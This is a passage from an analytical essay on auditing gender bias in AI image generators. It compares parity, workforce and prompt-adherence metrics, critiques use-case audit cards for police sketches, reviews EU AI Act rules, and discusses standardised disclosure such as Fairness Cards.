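A generator that draws many women when the prompt doesn't specify gender isn't always good at drawing them on request. In HEIM, minDALL-E ranked first on gender balance but did badly at matching prompts. In INFELM, SDXL Lightning was more skewed on gender than DALL-E 3 but made fewer gender errors, although both error rates were so low that few users would notice.

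The example treats the percentages as each generator's true long-run rates, but an audit has to estimate them from a sample. With 100 pictures per request, an auditor couldn't be confident that A has the smaller adherence gap, because the difference is nine points and the margin of error on the comparison would be about ten. With 200 pictures per request, the margin would fall to about seven.

### What a police sketch should be tested for

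All three scores are based on the assumption that the pictures represent a group of people. A police sketch depicts one person, which changes the problem more than switching reference distributions does.

Suppose a witness says that "a person" in a dark jacket took her bag, and can't say whether it was a man or a woman. A generator that met the equal-shares standard would sketch a man in half of such cases and a woman in the other half. The totals for the year would be balanced, but the sex shown in each sketch would still be a random guess.

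Following crime statistics would make the generator's guess right more often, but detectives already know those statistics and could end up counting them twice. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that four in five local robbers are men, so the odds that the robber is a man are 4 to 1 before anyone draws anything. The witness tells the detectives nothing about the robber's sex, and the generator follows the statistics and draws a man. If the detectives take the face as the witness's testimony, and think such testimony is nine times as likely when the robber is a man, their odds become 36 to 1, or about 97%.

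An image generator that draws sketches from witness descriptions should be judged against what the witness said. An audit has to check whether the sketch shows every attribute in the description correctly and whether it adds attributes that the witness never gave.

Checking whether a suspect sketch shows the stated attributes is a form of prompt adherence test. An auditor can collect descriptions, generate sketches from them, and count for each group of suspects how often a stated scar, age or skin tone appears. If sketches of "a woman of about sixty" are wrong far more often than sketches of "a man of about sixty", the tool serves some victims and investigations worse than others.

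Invented attributes are harder to test, because a realistic portrait has to show some skin tone and some apparent sex. One approach is to run the same description with many seeds and check that the stated attributes stay the same while the unstated ones vary. If 100 faces for "a person in a dark jacket" are all men, the generator has added a detail the witness did not give. This test can expose the problem but not solve it, because police will circulate one face and somebody still has to choose it. The auditor should also test whether the tool does what a good one would, which is to ask the witness, show several possibilities, or leave the feature vague, as a pencil artist can.

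*IdentiFace* (2026), which presents a system for generating suspects' faces, treats the same two difficulties as engineering problems. A verbal description fits many faces (conditional ambiguity), and repeated runs produce different faces (sampling variance). The paper proposes getting more information from outside the model, so the system accepts rough sketches and very low-resolution images of the face along with the text, and lets the user edit selected areas.

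According to *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging*, police publish a composite face in the hope that someone will recognise it, so it needs to be a good enough likeness rather than an exact copy. *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?* explains that forensic researchers usually test composites by asking people to name the person shown or rate the likeness. Neither test involves a target mix of men and women.

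An average likeness score can hide a generator's tendency to draw one group by default. In a test with 80 men and 20 women as targets, where the witnesses never mention sex, a generator that always draws men would get the sex right 80% of the time but be wrong for every woman. The auditor therefore has to report the results for each group. The same goes for technical measures of similarity. Contreras, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion*, compared three ways of making sketches, and the simplest got the best structural similarity, 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A police force can't tell from an average like that whether the tool works as well for women as for men.

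Even people who favour use-specific audits can rely too much on demographic counts. Luna and colleagues reject one-size-fits-all evaluation, and one of their THUMB cards (audit templates for particular uses) covers police sketches. The card rightly includes the unequal treatment of requests for a female suspect, but it also recommends measuring the gap between the shares of men and women, or the deviation from real-world shares. Those counts help auditors discover that a generator draws men by default. They make no sense as targets, because a tool could meet either one and still invent the suspect's sex in every sketch.

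### Would a common battery be enough?

The best reply is that this argument refutes only the use of a single score. An independent tester could run a fixed set of tests on every generator and publish its parity gap, its distance from the workforce and its adherence gap. The school could then use the first figure, the statistics office the second and the architects the third, without any of them having to design an audit.

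This reply deals with the choice of metric. The three customers in the example could each find the right generator from the table of scores above, and a tester could add a column for police sketches. The battery can also handle much of the disagreement about references. If the tester publishes the raw shares (15% and 40%), anyone can compare them with another country's workforce in a few seconds. This should reduce much of the enthusiasm for separate audits, since many of the supposed conflicts between uses are about which column to read.

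The prompts are a bigger problem. GPT Image 2 drew only men when asked for someone programming alone, but nearly as many women as men when asked for people programming together. A battery with only solo prompts would therefore badly mislead a lecturer whose slides all show teams. The tester could include both kinds of prompt and publish the results separately, so that the lecturer can weight them appropriately. This works as long as the battery contains prompts like the lecturer's, but the lecturer has to know which prompts those are, and a table of generators doesn't show that. This leaves the user to specify Wallach and colleagues' population.

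Pass marks are harder still to standardise, because an 80% success rate might be tolerable in one product and is far too low in another. Generator B gets one in five requests for a woman engineer wrong. In the architects' design tool, the user sees the mistake and tries again. But if a recruitment site used B to illustrate job advertisements and published the pictures unchecked, about 200 of every 1,000 advertisements meant to show a woman engineer would show a man.

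Smith and colleagues distinguish between describing or comparing models, which doesn't require a pass mark, and claiming that a model is fair enough to certify, approve or deploy, which does. Anyone making that claim also needs to defend the target and allow for error. They found that most papers don't defend their target, and they warn that a generator can produce a 50/50 split and still serve a group badly. A battery of tests can therefore rank generators without a pass mark, but the school needs one to decide whether to buy a generator.

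A regulator could set a common minimum, for example that no generator should fail more than a quarter of requests for any group, and impose stricter limits on riskier products. But people can easily mistake such a minimum for a verdict, as they have with the four-fifths rule. In employment law, as Selbst and colleagues stress, the rule only begins the inquiry, and even an employer with a job-related test can lose if it refused an equally effective but less discriminatory one. Computer scientists often adopted the number without the rest of the procedure. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) calls this sort of borrowing from another discipline "epistemic trespassing".

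The battery is also weak at testing the system as served to users. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two components can each meet a fairness standard while the system built from them does not. They mention this as a particular worry when ChatGPT is paired with DALL-E, because one handles text and the other pictures. Prompt rewriting alone can change which generator is better.

Suppose the school's design software changes "an engineer" to "a woman engineer" half the time and "a man engineer" the other half. Suppose also that whenever a generator gets the gender wrong, it draws the other one. The share of women is then:

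women = ½ × (compliance for women) + ½ × (1 − compliance for men)

For A this is ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.455, and for B it is ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.41.

| Score with the prompt rewriter | Generator A | Generator B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.09 | 0.18 | A |
| Distance from workforce | 0.295 | 0.25 | B |
| Adherence gap | 0.09 | 0.18 | A |

The school should now choose A, and the statistics office would do slightly better with B, if it were willing to use this software at all. The published table of base models implied the opposite in both cases. The table was accurate, but it described generators without a rewriter, and the school was buying software that has one. Running the same tests on the finished software would reveal the reversal, but only the seller, or somebody else with access to the software, can do that.

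## Auditing by use-case profile

If the use should determine the test, auditors need a way to choose tests for each use. If every school, hospital and police force invented its own audit, outsiders would struggle to check the choices behind it. Luna and colleagues present the most detailed procedure so far for image generators in a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing. They start from a use-case profile, which describes one kind of use and states the harms to look for and the tests to run. They write up each profile on a one-page THUMB card.

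### From a use to a metric

The auditor describes the deployment context, works out how bias would appear in pictures made for it, states which harms could follow, and only then picks metrics.

A health agency might illustrate its website with generated pictures. Many people will see them, and some will absorb an idea of who is an expert and who is a patient. A prompt for "patients in a waiting room" might give a room full of men, which suggests representational harm. The auditor can test for this by counting the men and women shown. A prompt for "a woman doctor encouraging vaccination" might give a nurse, which suggests quality-of-service harm, so the auditor would compare how well the pictures match requests for women and requests for men.

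This order discourages auditors from choosing a convenient metric first and then finding a harm to fit it. It also leaves a written reason for each test, which outsiders can dispute. Luna and colleagues treat every harm as a hypothesis and don't conclude from a skewed count alone that anyone has been harmed.

Their list has five harms: representational, stereotyping, dignitary, quality-of-service and allocative. A harm had to meet three conditions to get on it:

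1. Scholars of fairness or of technology's social effects had already established the concept.
2. Research on gender bias in generated images had already observed it.
3. It helped an auditor decide what evidence to collect.

The conditions exclude speculation, but the second also excludes any harm that nobody has studied yet. Allocative harm barely qualifies. The studies that Luna and colleagues cite for it concern viewers' beliefs and implicit associations, not people who lost a job or a fair hearing. Luna and colleagues therefore define the harm broadly enough to include changes in viewers' beliefs about who belongs in a role. Under the usual, narrower definition, those studies cover only an early step towards the harm.

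### The catalogue

For the last step, choosing metrics, Luna and colleagues compiled a catalogue from papers published between 2023 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, with a separate entry for each procedure that quantified gender bias. Each entry records whether the images are close-ups of faces or whole scenes, what the test examines, how the tester obtains it (from a classifier or human annotators, for example), and what the tester calculates.

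Counting the 38 entries gives this breakdown:

| Metric family | Faces | Scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender prediction | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Performance on a later task | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 26 | 12 | 38 |

Almost three-quarters of the entries predict gender, and those 28 are less varied than they look. Many differ only in arithmetic. Suppose there are two genders, the standard is equal shares, and *p* is the share of women. Four of the formulas then reduce to:

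gap between the shares = 2 × |p − ½|

largest relative deviation from equal shares = 2 × |p − ½|

total variation distance = |p − ½|

mean absolute deviation = |p − ½|

A generator that draws 20% women scores 0.6 on the first two and 0.3 on the others. The first two scores are always double the others, so any set of generators ranks in the same order on all four, and an auditor's choice among them changes only the unit.

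The choice of reference distribution and labeller matters much more. Only four of the 28 compare the images with real-world shares, and two more compare them with a reference or target that the auditor supplies. Most of the others treat an even split as ideal. Seven use CLIP to label gender, and a CLIP variant was the worst labeller that Lyu and colleagues tested.

An auditor who cares about prompt adherence has much less to choose from. Only one of the 28 gender-prediction entries measures whether the gender in the picture is accurate. Among the later-task metrics, two compare how well pictures match prompts for women and for men, and one uses people's judgments of whether the gender in the picture is what they expected. The closest entry for unrequested details, which matter a great deal in a police sketch, compares the objects that appear in pictures of women and of men.

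Luna and colleagues don't present the catalogue as complete or as a ranking, and its imbalance reflects what other researchers chose to publish. But the imbalance limits their procedure. Even an auditor who reasons carefully from use to harm will usually end up counting men and women again, because that is mostly what the available methods do.

### The police-sketch card, field by field

A THUMB card has five fields. Luna and colleagues fill them in as follows for what they call law enforcement forensic imagery.

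In this use case, investigators use a generator to draw a suspect from a text description, such as a witness's account. The picture may influence their judgement even if nobody treats it as decisive.

In the card's scenario, an investigator asks for a sketch of "a person" who committed a robbery, and the generator draws a man by default. The card also describes "stereotype injection", in which a word such as "convicted" brings in stereotypes along with the stated gender. Men then appear in more aggressive poses, and women in submissive poses and more revealing clothes. The card cites a real case, Forensic Sketch AIrtist, a 2022 hackathon project that experts warned could worsen racial and gender bias in witness descriptions.

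The **harms example** field holds sample pictures of the problem. They help a reader understand what to look for, but a few pictures can't show how often the problem happens.

**Harm hypotheses.** All five harms are on the card.

Luna and colleagues recommend using all three families of metric. The auditor counts men and women in the images, uses embeddings to look for links between gender and criminality, and checks whether safety filters or prompt matching treat the two groups differently. The auditor should also record the generation settings and the labeller's known failings, and repeat the tests with other seeds and prompt wordings.

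Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor generates 100 sketches of "a person who robbed me" and gets 80 men and 20 women, in a city where 80% of convicted robbers are men. The gap between the shares of men and women is 0.6, which suggests severe bias, but the deviation from the real-world share is zero, which suggests none. The card includes both metrics but no rule for choosing between them to reach a verdict. Neither metric is a sensible target for a sketch of one person.

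The advice to repeat the test with new seeds is more useful, because it can expose details that the generator has invented. Luna and colleagues also suggest measuring the mismatch between the picture and the user's expectations, which for a police tool could mean asking the witness. Unfortunately, this suggestion is in a separate summary table and not on the card.

The card doesn't cover race either, although the warnings about Forensic Sketch AIrtist concerned race as well as gender. A police force could complete every field without learning whether the tool depicts skin tone accurately. Luna and colleagues describe covering other protected traits as a natural next step.

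### Are the three cards really different?

Luna and colleagues wrote two more cards, one for public communication in media and health and one for educational and creative work. Here are the three side by side:

| | Police sketches | Media and health | Education and creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | High | Limited | Minimal |
| Typical problem | The suspect is a man by default | A woman doctor comes out as a nurse | A woman teacher smiles when the prompt says "no smile" |
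| Harms | All five | All five, with allocative harm as an indirect effect of wide exposure | All except allocative |
| Counting genders | Yes | Yes, as the starting point | Yes, as the baseline |
| Comparing embeddings | Yes | Yes | If role stereotypes are a concern |
| Later-task tests | Yes | Yes | If the product is likely to raise safety or dignity problems |
| Records to keep | Settings, labeller's failings, repeats with new seeds and wordings | Prompts, settings, labeller's limits | Prompts and settings |

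The metrics are nearly the same on every card, but the cards differ in how many metrics are optional and how thoroughly the auditor has to document the work. A cautious school that included every optional metric would run much the same tests as the police.

Luna and colleagues explain that the risk tier only guides how strong the evidence should be before anyone draws a conclusion, and isn't a standard to meet. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for riskier uses.

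But the case for use-specific audits depends on the stronger claim that different uses call for different tests. The three cards vary the prompts but barely vary the metrics, leave the choice of reference to the auditor, and set no pass marks. Someone who prefers a common set of tests could accept all three cards, run every test once, and ask for extra repeats when the customer is a police force.

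Luna and colleagues' summary table also matches one harm to an unsuitable metric. When a prompt asks for a woman doctor and the generator produces a nurse, the table classes the error as a quality-of-service harm and assigns it to the gender-prediction family of metrics. But if the nurse is a woman, a gender classifier would count the image as correct, because the generator's mistake was the occupation. An auditor who used only the table could therefore miss the error that motivated the test. The card itself also recommends comparing how well images match their prompts, which is a better test for this error.

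Without pass marks, the auditor has to find a standard elsewhere. Luna and colleagues suggest the organisation's own policies, its appetite for risk, or the law where it applies. The first two let a company decide how much bias to tolerate in its own product, although a completed card would at least make that decision easier to see.

Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework as a complete auditing procedure, and call for studies with developers, auditors and policymakers. An obvious first experiment would be to give ten auditors the same card and generator and see how often they reach the same conclusion, since the robbery example suggests that they would often disagree.

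### Do the tiers match the law?

The cards' tiers come from the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, and requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots and image generators. It sets few specific rules for most other uses.

Luna and colleagues put police sketches in the high-risk tier because law enforcement appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. But Annex III doesn't cover everything the police do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, and it has only five entries for law enforcement:

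- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detection
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing someone's risk of offending
- profiling people during an investigation

Drawing a suspect isn't one of the five listed uses, though a sketch tool might still fit under one of them. The entry on evaluating evidence is a possible fit, but the Commission excludes forensic reconstruction, image enhancement and crime-scene visualisation from it because such tools don't judge whether evidence is reliable.

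Profiling is a better candidate. The draft guidelines cover systems that use witness descriptions and other personal data to single out individuals as potential suspects. A program that only turns a description into a face doesn't single out anyone, but it becomes part of a system that does if the police link it to software that searches photographs of real people for a match. The Commission treats linked systems with a joint high-risk purpose as one system.

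So a sketch tool on its own probably falls outside Annex III, but adding a face search probably brings it within scope. This is an inference, because the draft doesn't discuss suspect sketches. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

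Classification also depends on the purpose that the provider declares, which may differ from how people use the system. A general-purpose generator doesn't become high-risk when a detective opens it in a browser and asks for the same sketch. Having an officer check each picture isn't enough to take a product out of the high-risk category.

The law gives even less support for separating the other two cards. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable way, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. This duty applies to the generator whether its pictures are used in a vaccination campaign or on a worksheet about volcanoes. Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which depends on whether a picture could pass for a real person, place or event. Health posters and classroom slides could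 both include pictures that meet this test and pictures that don't.

None of this involves a bias test. A generator that drew every doctor as a man would comply with Article 50(2) as long as it marked every picture as AI-generated.

Article 10 contains the Act's most direct duty on bias, which applies only to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must look for and correct biases in their training and testing data that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't set a metric or a pass mark, and a provider could examine its data carefully without counting who appears in the images its generator produces.

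For everyone else, testing is voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers and deployers of other systems use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection". Few image audits need this permission, since generated faces aren't those of real people. It could help someone build a better labeller from photographs of real people, but only if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be adequate.

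The amendments also affect who can test. A company that turns a general-purpose generator into a high-risk product takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. This could be very useful to a firm building a sketch tool with a face search. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

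### What applies now

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* traces the amendments to a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. They took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking of images, for generators launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
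| Marking of images, for older generators | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The marking dates come from Lewis Silkin. The National Law Review confirms that the delay to the high-risk duties covers law enforcement. So even if a sketch tool counts as high-risk, its provider won't have to meet the Act's rules on biased data until the end of 2027.

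From 2 December 2026, the unacceptable tier includes systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The ban fills a gap in the framework, since Luna and colleagues wrote no card for that tier because banned systems shouldn't be in use. The European Union describes such material as abuse of women in particular, so this is the most serious kind of dignitary harm.

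The ban also applies to an ordinary image generator whose provider never intended this use, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them. To check, a tester would have to try to defeat those safeguards. The catalogue's usual approach, which compares how often a nudity filter flags women and men, would not work here because a generator that undressed both equally often would show no disparity.

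### Profiles from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses the term "use-case profile", though more loosely, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A profile describes how an organisation will carry out these functions in one setting, given its requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST's examples are a hiring profile and a fair housing profile.

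A NIST profile includes the organisation's tolerance for risk, so it is a natural place to set a pass mark, which THUMB cards lack. It also doesn't depend on legal tiers, so a change in European law wouldn't make it out of date. But NIST prescribes no template, so a profile could be as specific as a THUMB card or state only general aims. Luna and colleagues complain that guidance from regulators and standards bodies stays at a high level, and such guidance probably won't help an auditor choose between two formulas.

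### A decision tree for language models

*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) gives much firmer instructions, though for language models rather than image generators. It defines a use case as a model and the population of prompts it will receive. The auditor then answers questions about the task, the prompts and the priorities of the people affected.

The task can be writing text, classifying things or making recommendations. Any tool that writes free text needs tests for toxic language and stereotypes.

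Next, the auditor checks whether the prompts mention protected groups, including through words like "he" and "she". If they do, the auditor may need a counterfactual test, which changes only those words and compares the outputs. If they don't, the auditor can skip that test because there is nothing to swap.

The choice of tests also depends on what the people affected want, even when two tools both write text and receive prompts that mention gender. A careers advice tool for schools should give a girl and a boy the same suggestions, so the auditor applies the counterfactual test. A clinical tool may rightly give men and women different advice on screening, so the auditor leaves that test out.

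What an auditor compares in a classifier also depends on priorities. For a program that identifies patients who need treatment, the harmful error is missing a sick patient, so the auditor compares how often that happens in each group. For a program that screens loan applicants, the harmful error is rejecting someone who should have had the loan. If the people affected care more about equal approval rates than equal error rates, the auditor compares approval rates instead.

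Bouchard's tree comes closer than the THUMB cards to supporting the case for use-specific audits, because it can rule out a test that would be wrong for the use. The cards only make some tests optional where the stakes are low. Bouchard's experiments also support the emphasis on prompts, since they found bigger differences between sets of prompts than between models.

Bouchard sets no pass marks for the tree and leaves them to domain experts, regulators and the people affected. The auditor also needs a representative sample of prompts, which the makers of a public chatbot may not have before launch. In such cases, Bouchard suggests monitoring the answers.

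An auditor can't reuse the tree unchanged for pictures, because the question about protected groups works almost in reverse. A language model can often summarise a meeting or explain a tax form without assigning anyone a gender. But an image generator given the prompt "an engineer" usually has to draw someone who looks like a man or a woman, so leaving gender out of the prompt makes demographic skew possible.

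A version for image generators could begin by asking whether the picture shows a particular person or stands for a group. For a particular person, the auditor would check the picture against the description and look for invented details. For a group, the auditor would ask whether users normally state a gender. If they do, the auditor would test whether the pictures follow the prompt and check what else changes with gender, such as whether a woman doctor gets the same white coat as a man. If they don't, the auditor would compare the share of each gender in the pictures with a stated reference distribution.

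These questions would lead the architecture firm to test adherence, the school to check whether groups appear in equal shares in its pictures, and the police to check sketches against witness descriptions.

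## The case for standard reporting instead of a standard test

Supporters of common tests and of use-case profiles both want to tell auditors what to measure. A third group would let auditors choose, but would standardise what they must publish about that choice.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), researchers at the advertising company Criteo, propose a form for this purpose, the Fairness Card, in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*. They argue that findings about bias rarely accumulate because each audit depends on dozens of choices and few auditors report them all. In their own experiment, one language model got opposite verdicts when they changed only the prompts. The Fairness Card records such choices. It describes the test rather than the model, unlike the model cards that many developers already publish. Unlike a THUMB card, it doesn't suggest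 which tests suit which use.

They would also consider the form less urgent if large studies found that audit verdicts stay the same across different prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals don't affect some groups more than others.

### The eight fields

A card should come with every release of a model or product, and with every paper that claims to have made a model fairer. It has eight mandatory fields:

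1. **Model and system.** The version, the type of output, the date of the training data, where people use the system, and how the served system differs from the base model.
2. **Intended use.** The target users, the high-risk settings, and the uses that the audit doesn't cover.
3. **Harms.** Which harms the auditor looked for, and whose point of view defines them.
4. **Groups.** Which traits the auditor tested, how they identified them, and which combinations they checked, such as darker-skinned women.
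5. **Procedure.** The prompt families, rewordings, seeds, number of samples and settings, and what the auditor did with refused requests.
6. **Metrics and decision rules.** The scores, the exact labeller or instructions to human raters, and a reason for any pass mark.
7. **Mitigations.** What the developer did to reduce bias, and what that made worse.
8. **Monitoring.** How the developer will check for bias after release and update the card.

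How much a card has to report depends on the claim it supports. An academic paper usually tests one version of a model under controlled conditions, so its card can leave out the product, the mitigations and the monitoring plan. A company's card has to include them, because other parts of the product also affect the pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, for instance, describes one set of classifiers that can block a written request, another that checks uploaded pictures, and a last check on the finished image, and a customer who gets no picture can't tell which of these stopped it.

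The card should include the scoring method because automatic scorers have their own biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls reward models, which score pictures for qualities such as appeal or match to the prompt, "inherently non-neutral". Developers use these models to choose training pictures, train generators and filter finished images, and testers use them to grade the results. The same scorer could therefore be used both to develop a generator and to test it.

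For image generators, Vladimirova and colleagues add requirements about the tests themselves. The prompts must include neutral roles ("a doctor at work"), pairs that differ only in gender, race or age, and varied settings, such as professional and casual or historical and modern. The auditor then measures five things:

- how often the pictures imply a protected trait
- which roles and traits go with which groups
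- who is at the centre or in the foreground
- whether the generator sexualises some groups more than others
- whether it makes more toxic pictures of some groups

The auditor also publishes the prompts, seeds, labelling instructions and a small sample of pictures.

The Fairness Card is less open than its supporters suggest, because auditors who have to run paired prompts and check every pair of main traits are already following part of a common test. But the card gives no formulas for the five measurements. One auditor might judge who is "centred" by the size of each face and another by its distance from the middle of the picture, and both would have filled in the card correctly.

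### A card for a stock-picture service

An imagined company sells generated pictures for brochures and websites. Its card, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version 3.2, tested on the public website in November 2026. Licensed base model with training data to March 2026, plus the company's prompt rewriter and two filters |
| Intended use | Advertising, brochures and websites. Not for news, police work or medical teaching |
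| Harms | Missing groups, revealing clothing, wrong or blocked pictures, as defined by a panel of customers and people from the groups shown. Effects on viewers not tested |
| Groups | Women and men with lighter or darker skin, in all four combinations. Three human raters per picture |
| Procedure | 40 jobs × 3 settings × 10 seeds = 1,200 neutral requests, then the same 1,200 for each of the four groups by name. Blocked requests count as failures |
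| Metrics and decision rules | Women in 44% of neutral pictures, against a reference of 50%. Revealing clothing on 6% of women and 1% of men. Pass mark: a correct picture for at least 85% of requests for every group, because complaints rise sharply below that |
| Mitigations | The rewriter adds a gender and skin tone to neutral prompts. It put people of the wrong sex or ethnicity in 9 of 200 historical scenes |
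| Monitoring | Same prompts rerun at every release and every three months, with changes published |

Suppose the filters blocked 180 of the 1,200 requests for darker-skinned women, and 969 of the remaining 1,020 produced correct pictures. The success rate is 969/1,200, or 81%, so the service fails its own test. If the company had excluded the blocked requests, the rate would have been 969/1,020, or 95%, and the service would have passed.

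Many audits throw out refused requests. Vladimirova and colleagues allow this as long as the card says so, but they also require the refusal rate for each group. They cite research by Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that safety rules cause language models to refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion mentioned. If a company tightens its filters, it might remove some degrading pictures but make it harder for some groups to get any picture at all, and a score based only on the finished pictures would show an improvement.

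The card also tells a buyer that the 44% came from the product with its rewriter switched on.

But none of the eight fields records who ran the test, who paid for it, or whether anyone independent checked it. The stock-picture company, for example, tested itself. A buyer would also want the form proposed in *Audit Cards* (2025), which has entries for the auditors' background, their access to the system, their time and funding, and any independent review.

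### The objection from local control

Some critics think a global reporting standard is a mistake in principle. They argue that no model is fair in the abstract, because ideas of fairness conflict and uses differ. In their view, the people who run each application should set its rules and give users control over the results, and a worldwide form would impose one set of norms on everyone.

Vladimirova and colleagues reply that varied uses make the form more necessary. If every school and agency adjusts a generator to its own needs, people still need to find out how its behaviour differs between settings and whether the adjustments leave some groups worse off. Without published evidence, they would have to trust each deployer's claims.

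They cite *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* for the objection, but that paper is closer to their own position than this suggests. Anthis and colleagues want evaluations designed for particular contexts, but they also want standards of responsibility for developers, and for companies to share how people actually use their systems and how the systems respond to real prompts.

The reply is a good defence of disclosure, but its description of the resulting evidence as "comparable" is too strong. A standard form lets someone read two audits side by side, but it doesn't put their scores on the same scale.

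Suppose one company reports a distance of 0.14 for its pictures of engineers and another reports 0.10. The second looks less biased. Their cards reveal that the first drew 30% women and measured against a workforce with 16%, while the second drew 40% and measured against equal shares. With the raw shares, a reader can recalculate:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 0.14 | 0.10 |
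| Distance from equal shares | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the workforce | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The second company is better by one standard and worse by the other. No one could have learned this from either published score, but disclosing two more numbers made it clear.

One company's result can be converted into the other's because the companies differed only in their reference distribution. If the first had asked for an engineer alone and the second for engineers in a meeting, arithmetic could not convert the results, and somebody would have to run one company's prompts on the other's system. The cards make that possible by listing the prompts, but the comparison then comes from a shared test, not from the reporting form itself.

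Disclosure also helps readers catch mistakes. In one passage, Vladimirova and colleagues put the highest rate of stereotyped words for one set of prompts at 6.5%, above the 5% threshold at which their own rule raises an alarm. Their filled-in card and full table both give 4.0%, which is below that threshold. They published the raw outputs, so anyone can check which figure is right.

### Limits that its inventors concede

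Vladimirova and colleagues admit that a company can choose flattering prompts, describe them perfectly and still mislead people. They recommend reporting the worst result for any group, giving the margin of error, and keeping the same prompts from one version to the next. Keeping the same prompts would stop a company from switching to an easier test after a bad year, but not from starting with an easy one.

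A form also can't settle disputes about values. The stock-picture company chose equal shares, two genders and two bands of skin tone. Someone who thinks the pictures should match the workforce, or that two genders aren't enough, will still object to that choice even though the card states it clearly. Vladimirova and colleagues say the card is meant to make such disagreements visible. They also concede that it doesn't directly deal with allocative harms, such as lost jobs or services.

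Secrecy is another problem. A provider may change a model or its filters without telling anyone, which leaves the existing card out of date. A sample card for an invented commercial chatbot shows how little a firm might reveal. It omits the details of the base model and most of the hidden instructions, and identifies the reworded prompts only by ID number. An outsider could use those numbers to check that two audits used the same prompts, but couldn't rerun either audit.

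Companies may not do even that much. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the reports that developers published with 186 models on how fully they covered seven subjects, including bias, with 1 point for a vague mention and 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outside evaluators, because the researchers searched for papers and leaderboards that evaluate models, and those naturally describe their evaluations. The developers' score is still strikingly low. In the sample that the paper breaks down by company, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, scored zero on bias.

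Reuel and colleagues also found that developers had been reporting less about bias over time, though the average recovered somewhat in the last quarter they studied. One developer they interviewed said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, or satisfy a regulator. A voluntary reporting form does little to change these pressures.

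### Who should disclose what

The Fairness Card has a field for intended use, which a stock-picture company can fill in easily. The provider of a general-purpose generator can't, because nobody knows in advance everything people will do with it. Raman and colleagues ask what regulators can reasonably require in that situation. They propose collecting information systematically and dividing the work between providers and deployers.

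Providers should disclose who receives their models and what fields those customers work in. If a recruitment site's pictures show only white men as managers, the fault could lie in the base model, in changes the site's owner made to it, or in the way staff use it. Without a record of who supplied what, the provider and the site's owner can each blame the other. The record would also show how far a single fault might spread. A person could see the same stereotype in a school textbook, a careers website and a job advertisement, all illustrated by products built on one generator.

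Providers should also fund research into how their decisions affect bias later on, since they control most of the development process and have the money. An image company could train two versions of a model on differently filtered pictures, let customers fine-tune both, and measure which biases survive. Raman and colleagues don't demand that providers publish their training data or fine-tuning methods, partly because companies treat them as trade secrets and partly because researchers can't yet say what such details imply for a finished product. Providers should still fix blatant faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of some group is offensive.

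Deployers are closer to the users, so they have different things to report:

- **Users.** Which social groups the users belong to, so that an auditor can check whether the product works worse for some of them.
- **Personalisation.** How much of a user's history the system keeps, and how that history affects its answers.
- **Uses.** What people do with the system, and whether the deployer has modified the model.

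Personalisation could easily make an image audit misleading. If a design tool learns from the pictures each customer keeps, a customer who has mostly kept pictures of men may get more men next time, while an auditor with a new account gets an even split. The auditor's result would be accurate for new accounts but wrong for most paying customers.

Much of this information is sensitive. Gay people, transgender people and people without citizenship may have good reasons not to share it with a company. Raman and colleagues would let deployers keep data about groups only for auditors and government agencies, stored separately from all other data. They suggest publishing the general method of personalisation and showing each user the details that concern them. They admit that a government could abuse such records for surveillance, and that heavy paperwork could favour large companies over small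 ones. They would therefore match the duties to the risk, including the severity of the harm and the number of people exposed.

### Eight kinds of evaluation

Disclosure also makes better tests possible. Raman and colleagues sort evaluations by three questions. Does the test happen before or after release? Does it use artificial cases or cases from real life? Do insiders or outsiders run it? Two answers to each question give eight combinations. The examples in the last column are invented:

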